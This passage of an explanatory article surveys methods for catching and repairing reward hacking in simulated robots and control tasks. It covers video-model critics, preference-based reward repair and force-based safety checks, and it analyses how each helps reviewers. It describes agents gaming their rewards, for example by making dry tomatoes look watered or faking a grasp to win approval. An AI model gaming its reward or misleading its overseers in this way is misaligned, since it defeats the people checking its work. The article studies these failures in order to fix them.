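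Gemini also compares each new video with the best one so far, and MoVLR keeps the new reward only if its video wins. This guards against relapses like the one in Eureka's dialogue, but Gemini has to answer "first" or "second" and can't declare a tie. GPT-4V chose a flawless video over a flawed one 96% of the time, but when both were equally good or equally bad, it made up a reason to prefer one. MoVLR repeats its assessments to reduce such errors. Repetition can't help with a fault that Gemini never detects, because Gemini both writes the criticism and chooses the winner.

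MoVLR walked farther and handled objects more accurately than two versions of the loop that gave the critic less to look at. One version supplied a text summary of the movement, and the other supplied four still frames. The results suggest that full video contains useful information that summaries and stills leave out.

Its walking was still slow. The instruction was to walk at about 1 metre per second, or 10 metres in the ten-second test, but the body covered 2.76 metres on rough ground and 2.25 on a slope. With a reward developed on flat ground and given no further critique, it covered 2.41 and 1.99 metres. With weakened leg muscles, it went slightly farther using the flat-ground reward (5.12 metres) than using one refined for the injury (4.8 metres). The extra rounds of critique therefore brought modest gains on two tasks and none on the third.

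MoVLR's "Human" baseline consists of rewards that experts wrote by hand. No human critic was given the videos that the vision-language model judged. *GROVE*, a similar system for simulated characters, also uses a vision-language model's judgement of movement to refine constraints written by a language model.

*VIRAL* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop that accepts feedback from either a person or a video model, so it is well suited to the missing comparison between the two. The video model, Qwen2.5-VL, describes what the policy does. A second model uses this description and training statistics to work out why the reward underperformed, and a third rewrites the code. Separating description from diagnosis fits the finding that GPT-4 could diagnose faults well from an accurate narration, though here the narration has to come from a small video model.

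The researchers tested the video model's feedback on Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two poles. Over ten runs, one round of feedback improved the success rate by 18.33% on average. They don't make clear whether the runs without feedback also got a second draft of the reward. If they didn't, part of the gain may have come from the extra attempt.

In VIRAL's evaluation, 25 people gave 1,777 ratings of how well videos of the results matched the text and image instructions, but these ratings were not used to revise the rewards. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues report no comparison between human and machine feedback.

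### Correcting only what the reward gets wrong

A critic that watches one video has to decide what counts as good enough, while a second video gives it a standard for comparison. Comparison helps machines too. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found that a video model got better at telling successful attempts from flawed ones when it was trained to pick the better of two recordings as well as to estimate progress.

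Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use comparisons to repair an existing reward. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, begins with a reward written by a person and a reference policy, which might imitate a few human demonstrations. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between that policy's rollouts and the reference policy's. It then learns a correction $g$:

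$$r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here $r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the original reward, and $g$ is a neural network that can add or subtract reward for any move from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$.

The walking robot from the start shows why the choice of correction matters. At $c = 0.1$, scrambling on the belly earns 0.7 per step and walking earns 0.6. Suppose the reference policy walks a little unsteadily and the reviewer prefers it. Either subtracting 0.2 from scrambling's reward or adding 0.2 to walking's would rank walking higher, but adding reward to the reference policy's rollouts would also reward its unsteadiness.

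The method chooses $g$ by minimising a sum of three terms:

- The preference term is large when the repaired reward ranks rollouts differently from the reviewer.
- The agreement term discourages any correction to a pair of rollouts that the original reward already ranked correctly.
- The disagreement term applies to pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly. It discourages changes to the preferred rollout, so the correction falls mainly on the rejected one.

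The last two terms are based on the assumption that faulty rewards are usually too generous. Their weights shrink over time so that the method can recover when this assumption is false. In experiments without these two terms, the repaired reward favoured the reference policy's poor actions, as the walking example suggests.

The agreement term can miss faulty lines in rewards written by language models, because a reward can contain such a line and still rank two rollouts correctly. Eureka's reward probably did this whenever its speed term outweighed the bonus computed from the wrong joints. The method would have no basis for changing the line in such cases.

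The reviewer also has to prefer the reference policy to the exploit. If the reference policy stood still, a reviewer might prefer a robot that at least scrambled forward. The original reward would also rank that robot higher, so the exploit would survive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, under assumptions that include error-free preferences. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

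### Results without a human viewer

The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks from an earlier set of reward-hacking problems. None involves a robot body.

| Task | What the original reward encourages | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitates real-world measures |
| Insulin dosing | Low costs at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few expert examples |
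| Motorway traffic | Automated cars blocking the entry ramp | Imitates a few human drivers |
| Watering tomatoes | Going to a spot where dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

On average over three training runs, the method matched or beat every alternative within the number of preferences tested. The alternatives included learning a reward entirely from preferences and learning a correction without comparisons to a reference policy. After only two batches of preferences, the method led on every task except traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch. It also outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. In a further test with a random reference policy, it still matched or beat the alternatives, so the comparison can be useful in practice even if the guarantee is weak.

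When the researchers trained new policies for longer on the repaired rewards, the results held up for the pandemic and traffic tasks but eventually got worse for insulin dosing.

A program, not people, generated all of these preferences from the true reward, with some random errors, because collecting enough from experts would have cost too much. This avoids the problem that video can hide what actually happened. In the tomato task, the exploit makes dry tomatoes look watered. A person shown the same misleading view might well prefer the exploit, but the program knew which tomatoes were dry. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested noisier preferences, but random errors don't reproduce the effect of an illusion that fools every viewer.

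Using real reviewers would also bring back the risk that led to the faked grasp, because the method would learn the correction $g$ from their approval. The method's preference for subtracting reward should limit this risk, because a misleading pose would earn little extra reward. A language model could also write the correction as code, which people could then read. No known study has tried either approach with people watching robot videos.

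### Where each check helps

A machine critic most clearly helps with the first of the four conditions for removing an exploit, that the exploit occurs in a rollout the reviewer is shown, because it can screen far more videos than a person can watch. Suppose a severe fault occurs in 2% of 1,000 recorded runs. At the rates RoboGaze's system reached with Gemma, the critic would flag about 18 of the 20 faulty runs and 137 of the good ones. If each video lasts 30 seconds, a person could watch those 155 in about 80 minutes, while the full set would take more than eight hours. Without the re-examination step, the person would have to watch 793 videos. These rates come from generated videos, so the example illustrates the trade-off but doesn't predict how a critic would perform on real rollouts.

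The critic gives mixed help with the third condition, recognising the fault. It can suggest problems that a reviewer had not considered, but someone must check whether they happened. A reference policy gives more dependable help. ICPL's reviewer may see six policies that share the same exploit, and a policy from another source would give the reviewer something different to compare them with. It would also make near misses easier to judge.

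Reward repair does best on the fourth condition, removing the exploit without restoring an old fault. It keeps every earlier preference and fits the correction to all of them, so an old complaint still counts even if nobody repeats it. Eureka's procedure lacked this protection when GPT-4 dropped the penalty for a low torso.

Neither method meets the second condition, because neither makes a hidden fault visible. Doing so requires a different measurement. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges the safety of simulated robot arms from the positions of objects and the forces between them, and counts a contact once its force exceeds 0.1 newtons for several frames. In one example, a robot has to move a coffee can that is supporting a bottle. If it moves the can straight away, the bottle falls, but an ordinary success check passes because the can reaches the plate. The safety check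 catches the fall because the researchers specified the hazard in advance, as they did for each of their 97 tasks. A person watching the video could also object to a hazard that nobody had specified.
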